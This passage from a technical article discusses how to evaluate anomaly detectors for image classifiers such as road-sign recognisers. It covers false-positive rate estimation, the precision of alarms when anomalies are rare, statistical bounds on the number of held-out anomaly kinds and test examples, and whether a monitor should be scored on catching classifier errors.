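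Step 4 needs a lot of normal data. A threshold set to flag 5% of 1,000 normal images will typically flag between 3.6% and 6.4% of new ones. For the best detector of anomalies from N(3,1), the true-positive rate varies from about 89% to 93% over this range. That spread is almost as large as the gap between the supervised and unsupervised detectors in the three-Gaussian example, 91% against 85%. With 10,000 normal images, the false-positive rate will usually be within half a percentage point of 5%.

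Testing on normal data from a later period shows whether the false-positive rate rises when conditions change. Zhang and colleagues added damaged and restyled ImageNet photographs to their normal test data, and the AUROC of most detectors on near anomalies fell by more than ten points. For softmax confidence, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608. A detector that performs well on normal images from the same month as its training data may therefore raise far more false alarms the following winter.

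Data from a later period is much less useful for measuring how many anomalies a detector catches. If one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, 10,000 road images contain only about ten. The developer also has to label a random sample of the images that neither detector flagged, because checking only the flagged ones would never reveal an anomaly that both missed. The developer therefore still needs the separate collection of held-out kinds of anomaly to measure the true-positive rate.

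### How often an alarm is right

When anomalies are rare, most alarms are false even for a good detector. If one input in 1,000 is an anomaly and both detectors have a 5% false-positive rate, a supervised detector that catches 91% of anomalies is correct in 1.8% of its alarms, and an unsupervised one that catches 85% is correct in 1.7%. An operator would hardly notice the difference and might switch off either detector.

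The comparison should therefore use a false-positive rate that the system could tolerate. The next table compares the best supervised and unsupervised detectors for known anomalies from N(3,1), first at a 5% false-positive rate and then with thresholds strict enough for half the alarms to be correct.

| Requirement | Supervised catches | Unsupervised catches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% false-positive rate | 91% | 85% |
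| Half of alarms correct | 35% | 26% |

At the stricter setting, both detectors miss most anomalies, but the supervised one catches about a third more. Its advantage on known kinds is therefore larger than it appears from the 5% figures. Checking such a strict threshold takes far more normal data, since the supervised detector is allowed to wrongly flag only about 3.5 normal inputs in every 10,000.

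### How many held-out kinds are enough

Suppose a developer holds out ten kinds of anomaly and the detector catches all ten, where "catches" means that it flags at least 80% of the examples of a kind. If it would miss a share p of all future kinds, and the ten are a random sample of those kinds, the chance of catching all ten is (1 − p)¹⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

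p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

A detector that catches all ten kinds of anomaly in a test could still miss about a quarter of future kinds. If it misses one of the ten, the upper bound on the share of future kinds it would miss rises to 39%.

| Kinds held out, all caught | Upper bound on share of kinds missed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Collecting more examples of the same ten kinds of anomaly does not lower the bound. It gives a more precise estimate of how well the detector handles those kinds, but no information about others. The three-dataset test has the same problem because its 308 triplets reuse nine outlier datasets, and so provide much less independent evidence about new kinds than 308 separate datasets would.

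The calculation also assumes that future kinds come from the same source as the held-out ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose NINCO's classes at random, because nobody can sample randomly from everything a system might encounter. A perfect result on its 64 classes therefore would not justify the 4.6% upper bound that a random sample would give. Closely related kinds also weaken the evidence, since ten variants of a cracked lens may provide little more evidence than one.

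### How many test examples are enough

The number of examples of each kind matters for a different reason, since with too few, the measured difference between two detectors may be chance. Ye and colleagues prove how many test inputs are enough to estimate the difference in true-positive rate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If a share α of the test inputs are anomalies, the required number is

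n ≥ (8/ε²) × [ ((2 − α)/α)² log( 2/(1 − √(1 − δ)) ) + K log(2/δ)/(1 − α) ]

The first term inside the brackets covers the error in estimating the true-positive rates. The second covers the error in setting the thresholds on a finite sample of normal inputs. K depends on how steeply the score distributions change, and the theorem assumes that these slopes have a limit.

The paper's printed formula for K divides the slope limit for anomalies by the one for normal data, then adds the squares of this ratio for the two detectors. But the assumptions in the proof lead to a product instead of a ratio. The ratio cannot be right, because multiplying every score by ten would change it even though the detector's decisions would stay the same.

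The bound is also too loose for planning a test. If 10% of the test inputs are anomalies, the first term alone requires about five million inputs to keep the error within five percentage points with 95% probability. If the thresholds are fixed and the anomalies labelled, a standard calculation requires only about 1,540 anomalies, or 15,400 inputs in total, even in the worst case. The requirement falls to about 310 anomalies if the two detectors disagree on only 20% of the anomalies.

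The theorem is still a useful guide to how the error shrinks. Halving it takes about four times as much data, and differences estimated from test sets with few anomalies are unreliable. Ye and colleagues checked this by comparing Deep SVDD with Deep SAD 1,500 times on synthetic data. With 10,000 normal inputs for setting the threshold, the estimated difference varied half as much with 20% anomalies as with 1%.

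The guarantee applies to two detectors that have already been trained, and assumes that the test anomalies come from the same distribution as future ones. It does not cover variation between training seeds or kinds of anomaly missing from the test set, and either can affect the comparison much more than sampling error does.

### Scoring the detector on the classifier's errors

All these measurements score a detector on whether it flags inputs from outside the normal distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should instead be scored on whether it catches the classifier's wrong answers.

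One reason they give is that the boundary of the normal data is unclear. They made CIFAR-10 images progressively brighter, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. No particular step marks where the images become anomalies, but the classifier's wrong answers can be identified at every step. At the 80% step, a monitor that flagged every brightened image would reject four correct answers for each error.

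Their other main reason is that a classifier also makes mistakes on normal data. They simulated a perfect anomaly detector for 27 combinations of normal data and anomalies, with two networks each. Even when all the anomalies came from new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases. Among the six real monitors they compared, the best at finding anomalies were not always the best at finding errors.

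The problem is much greater when anomalies are rare. Suppose a sign classifier is 99% accurate on German signs, and one sign in 1,000 is foreign and has no correct class. Among 1,000 signs, the classifier makes about ten errors on German signs and one on the foreign sign. A perfect anomaly detector would catch only the error on the foreign sign, which is 9% of the total. In a test with equal numbers of German and foreign signs, the same detector would catch 99% of the errors.

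The case for scoring anomaly detection separately is strongest when the anomalies belong to new classes. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier cannot be right about a class it does not have, so it misclassifies every such anomaly. Shafaei and colleagues argue that a prediction's error is bounded only if the input comes from the distribution on which the classifier was tested. If the detector removes the anomalies, the developer can expect the classifier to keep its measured accuracy of about 99% on the remaining inputs. Without the detector, that accuracy may not apply.

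Scoring on errors also ties the result to one version of the classifier. After retraining, the classifier may correctly identify a brightened stop sign that it used to get wrong, while a Chinese sign is still an anomaly. A correct answer on a badly damaged image may also be luck, and a developer might not want the monitor to accept it.

An anomaly score and an overall error score cannot replace each other. An anomaly score alone would not show the loss of classification accuracy that Li and colleagues measured after outlier exposure, and an overall error score could hide poor detection of foreign signs because mistakes on German signs are far more common. A developer choosing between a supervised and an unsupervised detector can avoid both problems by counting unflagged errors and wrongly rejected correct answers separately for ordinary German signs, German signs in bad conditions, and signs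 of new classes.
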